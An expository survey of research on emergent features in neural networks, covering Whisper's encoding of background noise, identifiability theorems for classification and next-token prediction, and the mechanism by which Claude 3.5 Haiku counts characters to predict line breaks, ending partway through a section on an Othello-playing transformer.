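For some properties, it is less clear whether a task rewards detecting or ignoring them. A speech recogniser has to produce the same transcript whether or not a dog is barking, so engineers have often assumed that a robust recogniser's activations should not vary with background noise, and have designed training methods to achieve this. *Whisper-AT* (Gong, Khurana and colleagues, 2023) found that the activations of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, do vary with the noise.

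Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of speech from the internet, background noise included. Its training labels were transcripts, with no labels for other sounds. Gong and colleagues first mixed clean speech with everyday sounds from ESC-50, a set of recordings in 50 classes, and confirmed that Whisper's error rate rose less than those of other speech recognisers. They then played the sounds alone and trained a linear probe on each layer to identify the class. The probes on Whisper were the most accurate. In the other recognisers, accuracy fell in the deeper layers, which is consistent with their discarding the noise, but Whisper's last layer still held information about the class of sound.

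*Beyond Transcription* (2025) also found that noise becomes easier to decode as Whisper processes the audio. A probe that classified recordings as clean or noisy was 58.4% accurate at the input to the first layer and 90.0% accurate at layer 27 of 32. Later layers compute everything from the output of earlier ones, so they cannot add information about the noise, but they can put that information in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

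Speaking style shows a similar rise. In *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), a probe's accuracy at classifying seven styles rose from about 51% to 83% across Whisper's layers, although the activations for different styles were almost identical by a standard measure of overall similarity. A feature can therefore be easy to decode while accounting for very little of the variation in a layer.

Gong and colleagues then built a small readout that combines Whisper's activations across layers and time, and trained it to name sounds while Whisper's own weights stayed fixed. It added less than 1% to the computation:

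| Network | Readout | ESC-50 accuracy | AudioSet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, frozen | Linear, last layer only | 87.0% | 20.3 |
| Whisper, frozen | All layers and times combined | 91.7% | 41.5 |
| HuBERT X-Large, frozen | All layers and times combined | 83.6% | not tested |
| AST, trained wholly on naming sounds | None | 88.8% | 45.9 |

AudioSet contains over two million clips labelled with 527 kinds of sound, and networks are scored on it by mean average precision, from 0 to 100. The frozen speech recogniser came close to AST, a network built for this task. But its AudioSet score doubled when the readout became more elaborate, so part of that result reflects what the readout learned from the labelled clips. HuBERT, another speech network but one much less robust to noise, also retains a lot of information about sounds, as its score on ESC-50 shows.

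Gong and colleagues concluded that Whisper first encodes the type of noise and then uses that information to transcribe the speech. Their main evidence is that, across the 50 kinds of sound, Whisper transcribed speech more reliably over those that a probe could identify from its activations, and rarely did well over those that a probe could not. Some sounds were easy to identify but still ruined the transcript, perhaps because they overlapped too much with speech.

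This pattern fits Gong and colleagues' explanation, but it is only a correlation. Varied training data could have produced the robustness and the information about noise independently. Showing that Whisper uses the information would require removing the noise directions from its activations and checking whether transcripts of noisy speech get worse while those of clean speech do not. Gong and colleagues do not claim that every robust recogniser works this way, and they still recommend training for insensitivity to noise when data are scarce.

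### What an optimal classifier must recover

These cases show that networks develop useful intermediate features, but not that they have to. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024), Reizinger, Bizeul and Juhos proved that under certain assumptions ordinary classification recovers the hidden factors behind the data, up to a linear mixing. In *Complete or Sparse* (October 2026), Zhou and Klindt proved a version of this result with fairly simple conditions.

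Suppose that a list of numbers z describes the hidden causes of an input, such as how much snow and how many trees a photograph contains. The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. The causes determine the input through a continuous function, and the input determines the causes, so no information about them is lost.
2. Each class has a score that is a weighted sum of the causes. The scores are Wz, and the probability of a class is e raised to its score, divided by the total of this quantity over all classes (the *softmax* function).
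3. The network can compute any continuous function of its input in its last hidden layer, whose activations are h. It turns h into scores Uh in the same way, and h has at least as many units as W has independent directions.
4. Training reaches the lowest possible average error over all inputs that could occur, and not just over a sample of them.

Under these conditions, every optimal network satisfies

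h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W.

Az is a linear mixture of the causes, and the remainder ν(z) can be anything, as long as the output weights U cancel it.

The proof uses ratios of probabilities. A network with the lowest possible error gives every class its true probability. The softmax denominator cancels in the ratio of two classes' probabilities, so the logarithm of that ratio is the difference between their scores. Assumption 2 makes this difference a weighted sum of the causes, and assumption 3 makes it a weighted sum of the activations. Each pair of classes therefore gives a linear equation linking h to z, and enough of these equations determine Az.

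For a small example, let s be the amount of snow and t the number of trees, each measured relative to the average photograph. Here are two ways of labelling the same photographs:

| Classes | Scores | Differences from the last score | What they determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ski slope, forest, beach | s, t, −s − t | 2s + t, s + 2t | Both s and t |
| Winter, spring, summer | s, 0, −s | 2s, s | Only s |

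Under the first labelling, a photograph with s = 1 and t = 2 has scores of 1, 2 and −3, so the probabilities are 26.8% for ski slope, 72.7% for forest and 0.5% for beach. Dividing the ski slope and forest probabilities by the beach probability and taking natural logarithms gives 4 and 5. Solving 2s + t = 4 and s + 2t = 5 then recovers s = 1 and t = 2. A network that gives the right probabilities for every photograph must therefore encode both causes, although neither appears in any label.

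The network does not need a separate unit for each cause. One unit could carry s + t and another s − t, because the output weights can undo the mixing. A linear probe would still recover snow perfectly.

Under the second labelling, the seasons depend only on snow, and t appears in none of the equations. If the last layer has a single unit, that layer of the optimal network does not represent the trees. If it has two, the spare dimension may represent the trees, something unrelated, or nothing, and the error is the same. A network may therefore still represent a cause that the task doesn't need, but training does nothing to preserve it. The family-tree network, whose person units did not encode sex, is a similar case.

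The number of classes also limits how many directions in the activations the task can fix. Adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between scores matter, and K classes have at most K − 1 independent differences. Three classes can therefore fix at most two directions, and eight can fix at most seven.

This does not always limit the network to K − 1 causes. Zhou and Klindt also proved that if only a few causes are active at a time, and the labels depend on them in a suitable way, all of them can be recovered from fewer directions than there are causes. The earlier arrangement of three features in two units is an example, provided only one feature is active at a time. But recovering the causes then requires a method that exploits the fact that few are active at once. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, ordinary linear regression fell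 well short of recovering them, and dictionary learning, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, became less accurate as more causes were active at once.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem explains why a scene classifier's activations should contain information about objects that distinguish scenes. It does not explain why single units should detect those objects, since it allows that information to be mixed across units in any way. This fits the Network Dissection experiment, in which rotating a layer destroyed most of the object detectors but a retrained classifier did just as well.

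Zhou and Klindt's explanation for single units needs more assumptions. The causes and activations must never be negative, the causes must follow a particular distribution within each class, the layer must have exactly as many units as there are causes, and training must favour small activations. Under these conditions, each unit represents exactly one cause. Simulated networks gradually reached this arrangement when the data matched the theory. Many units in real scene classifiers cannot go negative, but nobody knows how many causes a photograph has, so it is hard to check whether the other conditions nearly hold.

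Assumption 4 is also hard to meet. The original scene classifier was well short of the optimum, labelling about 50% of scenes correctly, while people manage about 80% according to MIT News. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that two language models can make nearly the same predictions and still have quite different activations in the layer before the output. So even a network close to the optimum may not have activations close to a linear mixture of the causes.

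Nelson and colleagues also distinguish between separate training runs arriving at the same features and those features matching the true causes. Their own theorem extends to middle layers. It shows that separate runs arrive at nearly the same activations there, up to a rotation or reflection, under a condition on how much the later layers stretch or squeeze distances. Showing that features match the true causes requires further assumptions about how the data arose, so finding the same detector in two networks is not enough to show that it corresponds to a real cause.

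### The parallel result for next-token prediction

Next-token prediction is also a kind of classification, with one class for each token. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, published a related theorem in January 2026. They assumed that hidden concepts, such as topic, tense or sentiment, give rise to both the text so far and the next token. Each concept takes one of a fixed set of values. Under three conditions, the last-layer activations f(x) for a text x are approximately

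f(x) ≈ A·ℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists the logarithm of the probability of every value of every concept, given the text.

The activations thus reflect how strongly the text supports each value. Suppose that sentiment is either positive or negative, and that a weighted sum of the activations gives the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities. This sum is 0 if the text makes both equally likely, about 2.2 if the probability of positive is 90%, and about 4.6 if it is 99%. A direction for sentiment would therefore also measure how clear the sentiment is.

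The conditions are:

- *Enough different tokens.* If f(x) has m dimensions, there must be m + 1 tokens whose output weights differ from one another in m independent ways.
- *Informative text.* The text so far must almost settle the value of every concept.
- *Similar implications.* Any two tokens must imply similar probabilities for the concepts, and the more nearly the text settles the concepts, the more similar these must be.

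Large language models usually have far more tokens than dimensions, so they can meet the first condition. The network with the sentiment unit could not, because it had 4,096 units and only 256 possible bytes. The theorem therefore does not cover that network, even though it is the best-known example of what the theorem describes.

Liu and colleagues defend the third condition by arguing that a token usually bears on only a few concepts. This is plausible for words like "the", but "superb" and "dreadful" imply very different sentiments, and researchers often look for concepts like sentiment, on which single words bear strongly. The formula may still be a good approximation for such concepts, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

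### Eight classes instead of a thousand

If features form because the labels require them, coarser labels should require fewer features. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, varied the number of classes while keeping the photographs, architecture and training procedure the same. They measured how closely a network's activations resemble activity in the visual cortex. This measure shows how much of the organisation of high-level vision a set of labels can produce, but it does not test for any particular feature.

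To make coarse labels, the researchers ran about 1.26 million photographs from the ImageNet collection through an existing network, such as OpenAI's CLIP, and found the directions along which its activations varied most. Splitting the photographs at the median of the leading direction gave two classes, splitting again along the next direction gave four, and so on up to 64. They then trained networks from scratch on these labels.

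To compare the networks with the brain, the researchers measured how much each pair of images differed in a network's activations and in recordings from the cortex, then correlated the two sets of differences. The recordings came from brain scans of eight people and from electrodes in two macaques. In both species, networks trained on as few as eight classes resembled high-level visual cortex at least as closely as a network trained on the usual 1,000 classes.

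The gap was larger for human judgements of similarity, based on 4.7 million trials in which people picked the odd one out of three objects. A network trained on eight classes derived from CLIP matched these judgements better than the 1,000-class network and every existing model in the comparison, including CLIP. It also grouped animals, food and vehicles more distinctly than the 1,000-class network, although these were not its training classes.

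Coarseness alone was not enough. When Mehta and Bonner cut the photographs by raw pixel values, which mainly reflect colour and brightness, the resulting networks resembled high-level visual cortex less than an untrained network did. The choice of meaningful labels mattered too:

| Source of the labels | Resemblance to human visual cortex | Agreement with human similarity judgements |
|---|---|---|
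| CLIP, 8 classes | Matched or exceeded 1,000 classes | Exceeded 1,000 classes |
| Three yes-or-no distinctions, 8 classes | Matched 1,000 classes | Exceeded 1,000 classes |
| WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns | Exceeded 1,000 classes only with 57 classes | Exceeded 1,000 classes from 10 classes up |
| Raw pixels | Below an untrained network | Not as good as the CLIP labels |

Each label taken from CLIP carries at most three bits of information, but the boundaries between classes reflect what CLIP learned from images and their captions. The three yes-or-no distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor) show that the effect does not depend on a pretrained network.

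The theorem accounts for some of this. A network can predict classes defined by brightness and colour without distinguishing a dog from a lorry, so the objective doesn't require it to represent the causes that make them different. Classes such as "natural, small, outdoor" depend on what the objects are, so a network has to represent a good deal about objects to predict them well.

The theorem does not explain why networks trained on eight classes should resemble the cortex as well as those trained on 1,000. Eight classes fix at most seven directions in the last layer, while 1,000 can fix up to 999. The explanation may lie partly in how Mehta and Bonner measured resemblance. In the snow example, an optimal network could carry 10s and t, or s and 10t, and its output weights would compensate. Photographs with similar amounts of snow would have the closest activations in the first case, and photographs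 with similar numbers of trees would in the second. The theorem allows both, but a comparison based on distances would treat them as very different. Coarse labels may therefore give more weight to the broad distinctions that also dominate the cortex, without adding any features.

A second analysis supports this reading. Mehta and Bonner let a linear model reweight each network's activations to predict the brain scans, which made the original distances matter less. The eight-class networks then approached the 1,000-class network, but matching it took 32 classes. But 32 classes fix at most 31 directions, and the theorem does not specify what fills the others. The researchers also scored whichever layer most resembled the cortex, which may not be the last layer, and the theorem describes only the last.

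The coarse labels also break assumption 2. The theorem requires class probabilities that change gradually with the causes, but a photograph just above the median belongs to one class with certainty, and a photograph just below it belongs to another. The theorem allows a network trained on pixel classes to lose information about objects, but it does not explain why training would make the network less like the cortex than it was with random weights.

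## A worked case: how a language model senses the width of a line

Theorems about optimal networks describe what a network's activations must contain, but not how the network computes it. Researchers have traced most of that computation for one emergent feature, a language model's estimate of the space left on a line of text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum width. Such text is common in pretraining data, including source code, email archives and court rulings.

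Researchers removed the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and inserted new ones so that each line held as many whole words as would fit within a set width. They used widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

The model's input is a list of numbers, one per token, with no image of the page. A token's number doesn't indicate how many characters the token has, and no label gives the width of a line. But a line break is itself a token, so the pretraining objective rewards any feature that helps predict it, just as it rewards features that track open brackets.

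### One line of text

In one of the test passages, the width is 50 characters and the third line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word is "aluminum". Counting each word together with the space before it gives:

| Word | Characters | Count so far |
|---|---|---|
| element | 7 | 7 |
| with | 5 | 12 |
| atomic | 7 | 19 |
| number | 7 | 26 |
| 13, | 4 | 30 |
| also | 5 | 35 |
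| called | 7 | 42 |

The line has 8 characters left. "Aluminum" and the space before it take up 9, which would bring the line to 51 characters, so the correct prediction is a line break. In a second version of the passage, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line only to 46.

The model has to infer the width from the earlier lines. The first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so this line alone narrows the limit to between 49 and 52 characters. At a limit of 52, "aluminum" would have fit. Gurnee and colleagues studied how the model uses the lengths of earlier lines, but did not test whether it makes the best possible inference from such clues.

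### Adding up the characters

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer. It keeps a running vector at each token position, called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds its output to that vector. *Attention heads* move information between positions. At each token, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 to that token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted average of information from them to the running vector.

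The vectors that enter the first layer vary with the length of the token. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple way for one head to add these lengths up. By default, the head puts all its attention weight on the last line break, from which it copies nothing. Each token since the break takes a fixed share α of the weight and contributes a vector whose size is proportional to the token's length. The output is then α times the character count. If α is 0.05 and each word is one token, the output is 0.05 × 26 = 1.3 at "number" and 0.05 × 42 = 2.1 at "called". After 20 tokens, no weight is left on the line break, so this head could not handle lines with more tokens than that.

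The real heads are cruder and divide the work between them. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head in the first layer puts its weight on the line break and pushes the estimate towards 5–20 characters. After that, it spreads its weight over the preceding four to eight tokens. Once no weight remains on the line break, the line must be about eight tokens long, and the head starts from an estimate of 40 characters, which it lowers if the tokens are short and raises if they are long. The words in the "aluminum" line average six characters with their spaces, so this head would push the estimate above 40.

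Other heads make the same switch at different distances from the break, and their summed outputs predict the count more accurately than any one head does. Five heads in the first layer together explain 93% of the variation in the count (R² = 0.93), and eleven heads across the first two layers explain 97%. This description leaves out the other components of each layer, which had about a quarter as much effect on the count as the heads did.

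### The shape of the count

A linear probe on the activations after the second layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the count does not lie along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages traced a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of their variance, and in the first three the curve looks like a helix. A linear probe can still work on a helix because a helix advances along its axis as it turns.

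The high R² also makes the count look more exact than it is. Probes that had to pick one of the 150 counts were typically off by about five characters, and in the "aluminum" line an error of one character is enough to make the word seem to fit. The estimate becomes more precise over the next few layers, though.

The researchers also analysed the count with a dictionary of ten million entries, built with a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten entries responded to the position in the line, each over its own range of counts, with wider ranges for larger counts. At the word "called", two were active, one for counts of roughly 35–55 and the other for roughly 45–65. The relative strengths of neighbouring entries indicate a position between them. Together, the ten entries reproduced the whole curve closely, with slight kinks.

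The researchers also used these entries to find the mechanism. They had first tried using only probes and substitutions, but made little progress because they were probing for the wrong quantities, such as a blend of token position and line width.

### Why a rippled curve works better than a line

To detect the end of a line, the model has to compare the character count with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying their matching components and adding the products. If the model represented counts and widths as points on a straight line, comparing a count of 42 with a width of 50 would give 42 × 50 = 2,100, and comparing it with a width of 100 would give 4,200. The second result is higher even though 58 characters are left instead of 8, so a high result would not show that a line is nearly full.

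A straight line also makes neighbouring counts hard to distinguish. If the counts were equally spaced along it, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. But transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors, which removes most differences in length.

Giving each count its own direction would solve both problems, but it would be wasteful. It would also make 42 as different from 43 as from 143, so a small counting error would be as bad as a large one.

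A curve is a compromise, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that counts lie on a circle, with 2° between neighbours. Comparing two counts then gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is highest when they match. But the peak is very broad. Now add a second circle in two further dimensions that turns five times as fast, and average the two results:

| Difference between the counts | Slow circle only | Both circles |
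|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 18 | 0.81 | −0.10 |
| 36 | 0.31 | 0.65 |

The fast circle adds ripples to the curve, which separate nearby counts better. It also creates a false echo at a difference of 36, where the fast circle has made a full turn. Claude 3.5 Haiku's curve has the same pattern, which Gurnee and colleagues call *ringing*. The vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, those further apart point in partly opposite directions, and those further apart still are somewhat similar again. The echoes do little harm because an attention head turns its comparisons into weights with a softmax, which strongly favours the highest one.

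They also argue that the ripples are optimal, because if each count should resemble only its neighbours and only a few dimensions are available, the best approximation has ripples. That argument assumes counts arranged in a closed loop, with a pattern of similarity that the researchers chose, whereas real counts have a beginning and an end. The argument still roughly holds for real counts, since a sum of regular waves captures at most 10% less of the curve's variance than the best possible description with the same number of dimensions.

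### From the count to the line break

A second set of features, on the line-break tokens, encodes the length of the line that has just ended. These lengths lie on a curve similar to the one for counts, but the two curves point in rather different directions in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The highest similarity between a count and a line length was about 0.25.

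Certain heads, called *boundary heads*, transform both curves before comparing them. Afterward, the highest similarity is close to 1, and each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A boundary head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. In the example with two circles, turning the slow circle by 16° and the fast one by 80° lines up a count of 42 with a width of 50. The same turns line up 92 with 100, so one head can work for every width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such alignment.

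One boundary head is not enough, because its output can be nearly the same for two different amounts of space. For example, the first head the researchers examined could not distinguish 5 characters left from 17. Its output changed most when there were 0–10 or 15–20 characters left, while a second head's output changed most at 10–20 and a third's at 5–15. The sum of the three outputs has a distinct value for each amount of space.

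Near the end of the network, the space left on the line and the length of the next token lie in almost perpendicular subspaces. The activations can therefore carry both, and a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. With 8 characters left, "aluminum" needs 9, so it falls on the line-break side of the boundary. "Tin" needs only 4, so it stays on the line. When the researchers built such a boundary from average activations and applied it to real text, it separated line breaks from other tokens with an AUROC of 0.91. Some errors arose because the model had mispredicted the next word.

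The dictionary entries show the same last step. The most influential entry for the "aluminum" passage is active only when the likely next word is too long for the line. It raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two main inputs are an entry that promotes "aluminum" and one that signals the approaching end of the line.

Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might use their maximum or a running average. They also did not work out how it handles words made of several tokens.

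### Interfering with the count

If the model uses the curve, removing it should make the model worse at predicting line breaks and little else. Gurnee and colleagues removed the count's subspace from one early layer and measured the error in predicting the next token. The error rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. Removing the two-dimensional subspace that represents the space left on the line had the same selective effect.

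They then substituted other counts at the end of the "aluminum" passage by subtracting the average activations for a count of 42 and adding the average for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions, at three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. A smaller count should make room for "aluminum", and a larger one should not.

One test used strings of characters that mislead the model. Some of the counting heads also have a role in *git diffs*, which list changes to computer code. There, the characters "@@" can mark where to start counting instead of a line break. When the researchers put "@@" into the "aluminum" passage without changing the length of the line, these heads moved some of their attention weight from the line break to the "@@", and the model no longer reliably predicted a line break.

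To check whether any meaningless insertion would have done this, they tried 180 two-character strings. With most strings, the probability of a line break fell moderately from 0.79 but remained the highest of any token. A few strings disrupted the prediction badly, and most of those resembled code or separators, such as ">>" and "||". The more a string drew weight away from the line break, the more it tended to disrupt the prediction.

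The "@@" also distorted the model's answers when the researchers asked it to compare the lengths of two lines. Its answers were consistent with counting from the "@@". If the text after the "@@" was still longer than the other line, the model called the other line shorter. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to visual illusions, in which people misjudge a length because a normally useful cue misleads them, but they do not claim the causes are the same.

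### When the curve forms in training

These experiments describe a model after training. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari, ICML 2026) followed a small transformer as it learned to predict line breaks in synthetic text. The curve emerged fairly suddenly, at the same time as the model began to predict line breaks accurately.

Removing the count's subspace early in training had no effect. As the curve approached its final shape, removing it increasingly raised the error and suppressed line breaks. The model therefore came to rely on the subspace as the curve formed, rather than storing a count there long before using it.

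The changes in the weights looked like an escape from a *saddle*, a region where the error is nearly flat in most directions but falls in a few. Training makes little progress there until the weights start moving in one of those directions. Starting from smaller random weights delayed the transition.

All the text in this study had the same width. A network can learn a single width as a fixed threshold, so the experiment shows how a count forms, but not how a network learns to compare that count with a width that varies. A large model also learns many other tasks during pretraining, and the transition may be less sudden when some of those already require part of the same computation.

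### Attempts to reproduce the result

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, so attempts to reproduce the finding have used open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several model families on 1,000 documents with a line width of 150. The table shows how often each model's top prediction was a line break where one belonged, and how well a linear probe recovered the count at the best layer.

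| Model | Correct line breaks | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9–75.1% (whole family) | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (whole family) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

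Most of these models represent the count along a smooth curve. GPT-2's curve is less clear, and even the largest GPT-2 model is much worse at predicting line breaks than the smaller Pythia 410M. T-Tech attributes this to the training data, which fits the idea that a model acquires the feature only if the feature helps it predict its training text. But the model families also differ in other ways, and nobody has tested this idea by training the same architecture with and without fixed-width text.

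The probe's R² is a poor predictor of how well a model breaks lines. Pythia 160M has a higher R² than Pythia 410M but gets far fewer line breaks right, and Gemma 3 4B does well despite an R² below 0.5. Either some models use the count better than others, or a linear probe misses much of the information encoded in the curve.

The open models differed from Claude 3.5 Haiku in two ways. The count was easiest to decode between layers 3 and 18, rather than in the first two layers, and three dimensions usually captured most of the variance, instead of six. The open models' lower R² suggests a coarser count, which needs fewer ripples, and this might explain why fewer dimensions were enough. T-Tech's use of a single line width may also have contributed. In the stronger models, the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the width of 150 that T-Tech chose. Averages that change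 smoothly over any range tend to look like waves in this kind of analysis, so the method may partly account for the single turn.

T-Tech did not alter the activations, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did in Llama 3.1 8B, as reported in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. The average activations for each character count again lay on a helix, with 96.8% of their variance in three dimensions. Removing those three dimensions at layer 5 raised the average error in the position of the line break from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a line width of 150, while removing three random dimensions had no effect.

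They also used probes to fit an ideal helix to the activations, but removing its three dimensions did little damage at widths up to 150. Both sets of dimensions describe the count, but the model depends much more on the first set.

Todd and colleagues next trained the model to bring its activations closer to the ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. The average error over widths up to 300 fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on line breaks. But copying just the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so most of the benefit came from changes elsewhere in the activations. Training towards a straight-line reading of the count worked nearly as well as training towards the helix, with an error of 7.9. A better count clearly helps Llama, but these results only weakly support the idea that the helical shape is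 what matters.

The comparison by boundary heads has a closer parallel in a larger model. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words. Three heads in one layer responded increasingly strongly as the sentence approached its target length, each over a different part of the sentence. The model's representations of position and target length lay on matching curves, with the same ringing as in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

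The same heads also work when no instruction states the length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, followed by a third. When they replaced the activations at the end of the first two strings with activations from strings of 10–24 characters, the model predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length. They also searched ordinary text and found the heads' characteristic output near the ends of DNA sequences, table cells and tweets quoted in news articles. They picked these examples by hand and did not intervene on them, so the examples show where the heads are active, but not that the model's predictions depend on the heads.

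### The comparison with place cells

Gurnee and colleagues liken the ten dictionary entries to *place cells*, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. In both cases, a set of overlapping detectors covers a continuous range. The entries' ranges also widen as the count grows, much as animals' sense of number becomes less precise for larger numbers.

A place cell, though, is a physical unit that researchers can record directly, while the ten entries belong to a learned dictionary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) showed that sparse autoencoders can split a smooth curve among local detectors even when the curve has no natural divisions. In its tests on synthetic data, the number of entries that could be active at once determined whether a few entries jointly described a whole curve or many entries each covered a part of it.

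Gurnee and colleagues found nearly the same ranges with dictionaries of three different sizes, and they regard this division of the curve as the natural one. But Bhalla and colleagues got different outcomes by changing how many entries could be active, rather than the dictionary's size. The resemblance to place cells may therefore come partly from the dictionary method.

The boundary heads can also be compared to *boundary cells*, which fire at a particular distance from a wall. This second comparison has a firmer basis, because the heads are components of the model itself and each one responds most strongly at its own distance from the end of the line.

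## Why next-token training builds features the next token does not need

Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the character count from the start of a line, long before the count can affect the next token. If the line width is 50 characters and the current line has reached 12, a line break is very unlikely to come next, and just as unlikely at 15. Language models have many features like this, which do not help predict the next token at the positions where they appear.

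The training objective does not require such features. A network can keep or drop information that does not affect its prediction without changing its error, as with the trees that the season labels ignored. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) shows that the same is true of next-token prediction, so the error does not explain why the extra features form.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) examines how training changes the weights to try to explain why these features form. The paper calls a feature useless at a position if an optimal predictor would not need it to predict the next token there. Its explanation depends on the transformer's attention, which lets later positions use information from earlier ones, and on the transformer's use of the same weights at every position.

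### Three parts of the training signal

Let Lⱼ be the error in the prediction at position j. The total error L is the sum of the Lⱼ. The *gradient* ∇L lists how much L would change if each weight increased slightly, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction.

Now choose a position i and a layer, and let r be the residual stream there. Rofin and colleagues calculate the gradient of each error twice. The first time, they do it in the ordinary way. The second time, they treat r as a constant that does not respond to the weights, which gives ∇Lⱼ*. The difference between the two is the part of the gradient that passes through r. This splits the training signal into three parts:

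- *Direct learning*, ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ*, comes from the effect of r on the prediction of the very next token.
- *Pre-caching*, the sum of ∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ* over all later positions j, comes from the effect of r on later predictions, whose attention heads can read position i.
- *Circuit sharing*, the sum of ∇Lⱼ* over all positions, does not pass through r at all. It still changes r, because the weights that it adjusts also compute r.

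The starred terms cancel when we add the three parts, which leaves exactly ∇L.

A toy network with a single weight w illustrates this. Its inputs at two positions are 1 and 2, so its activations are r₁ = w and r₂ = 2w. The first prediction is r₁ and should be 1. The second is r₁ + r₂ and should be 5. Each error is half the squared difference between prediction and target. When w is 1, the first prediction is correct and the second is 3, which is 2 too low. The gradient of the second error with respect to w is −2 × (1 + 2) = −6, or −2 × 2 = −4 if r₁ is held constant. For r₁, direct learning contributes 0, pre-caching −2 and circuit sharing −4. Training therefore raises w, and with it r₁, even though the first prediction was already correct.

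Wu, Morris and Levine introduced the term "pre-caching" in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024). They trained small transformers on lists of numbers where the correct output was occasionally a sum of sines calculated from the ten previous inputs. In one version, the sum was needed only 1% of the time, so any given sine had about a 90% chance of never being used. The network still learned to calculate each sine in advance. When they blocked the gradient from later positions, the error rose from 0.096 to 1.10, not much below the 1.26 from always answering zero.

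### The majority task

Rofin and colleagues tested their explanation on sequences of 20 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three. The first ten tokens are random, and the other ten repeat whichever token was most common among them. For example, the first half might be:

B A C B B A C B A B

Suppose the first half of a sequence is nine random tokens, and the second half repeats whichever token was most common in the first. If B appears five times in the first half, the second half is all Bs. The feature of interest is the most common token so far. After five tokens, B leads with three, but this does not help the network predict the sixth token, which is random. The network needs the feature only to predict the tenth token and those after it.

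Direct learning therefore does not train the network to compute the leader at position five. Circuit sharing causes the network to compute it there anyway, because the weights that find the leader at position ten are also used at position five. Pre-caching can contribute too, since later positions can read a running result from earlier ones.

Rofin and colleagues blocked pre-caching with Wu and colleagues' *myopic training*, in which the error at one position cannot adjust the activations at another. They blocked circuit sharing by giving the two halves of the sequence separate weights. Probes recovered the leader from the first half least well when both were blocked, and better when either was allowed. In the ordinary network, circuit sharing contributed most during the first half, until the tenth token, where the next prediction begins to depend on the leader.

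Networks could solve this task without pre-caching, but a harder version required it. In that version, the second half repeats the token that most often followed an A. In the example this is C, because the three As are followed by C, C and B. One layer has to mark the tokens that come after an A, and the next has to count them. The marks never help predict the next token, so training can reinforce them only through predictions at later positions. Accuracy on the first token of the second half was 76% with pre-caching blocked and at least 99% otherwise.

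### A board inside an Othello model

The best-known case of a network encoding more than its next output seems to need comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must enclose a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, each given only as a list of the squares played, with no board, colours or rules.

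After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. At the network's best layer, a probe with a hidden layer was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Linear probes did much worse until Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled the discs by player instead of colour in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*.

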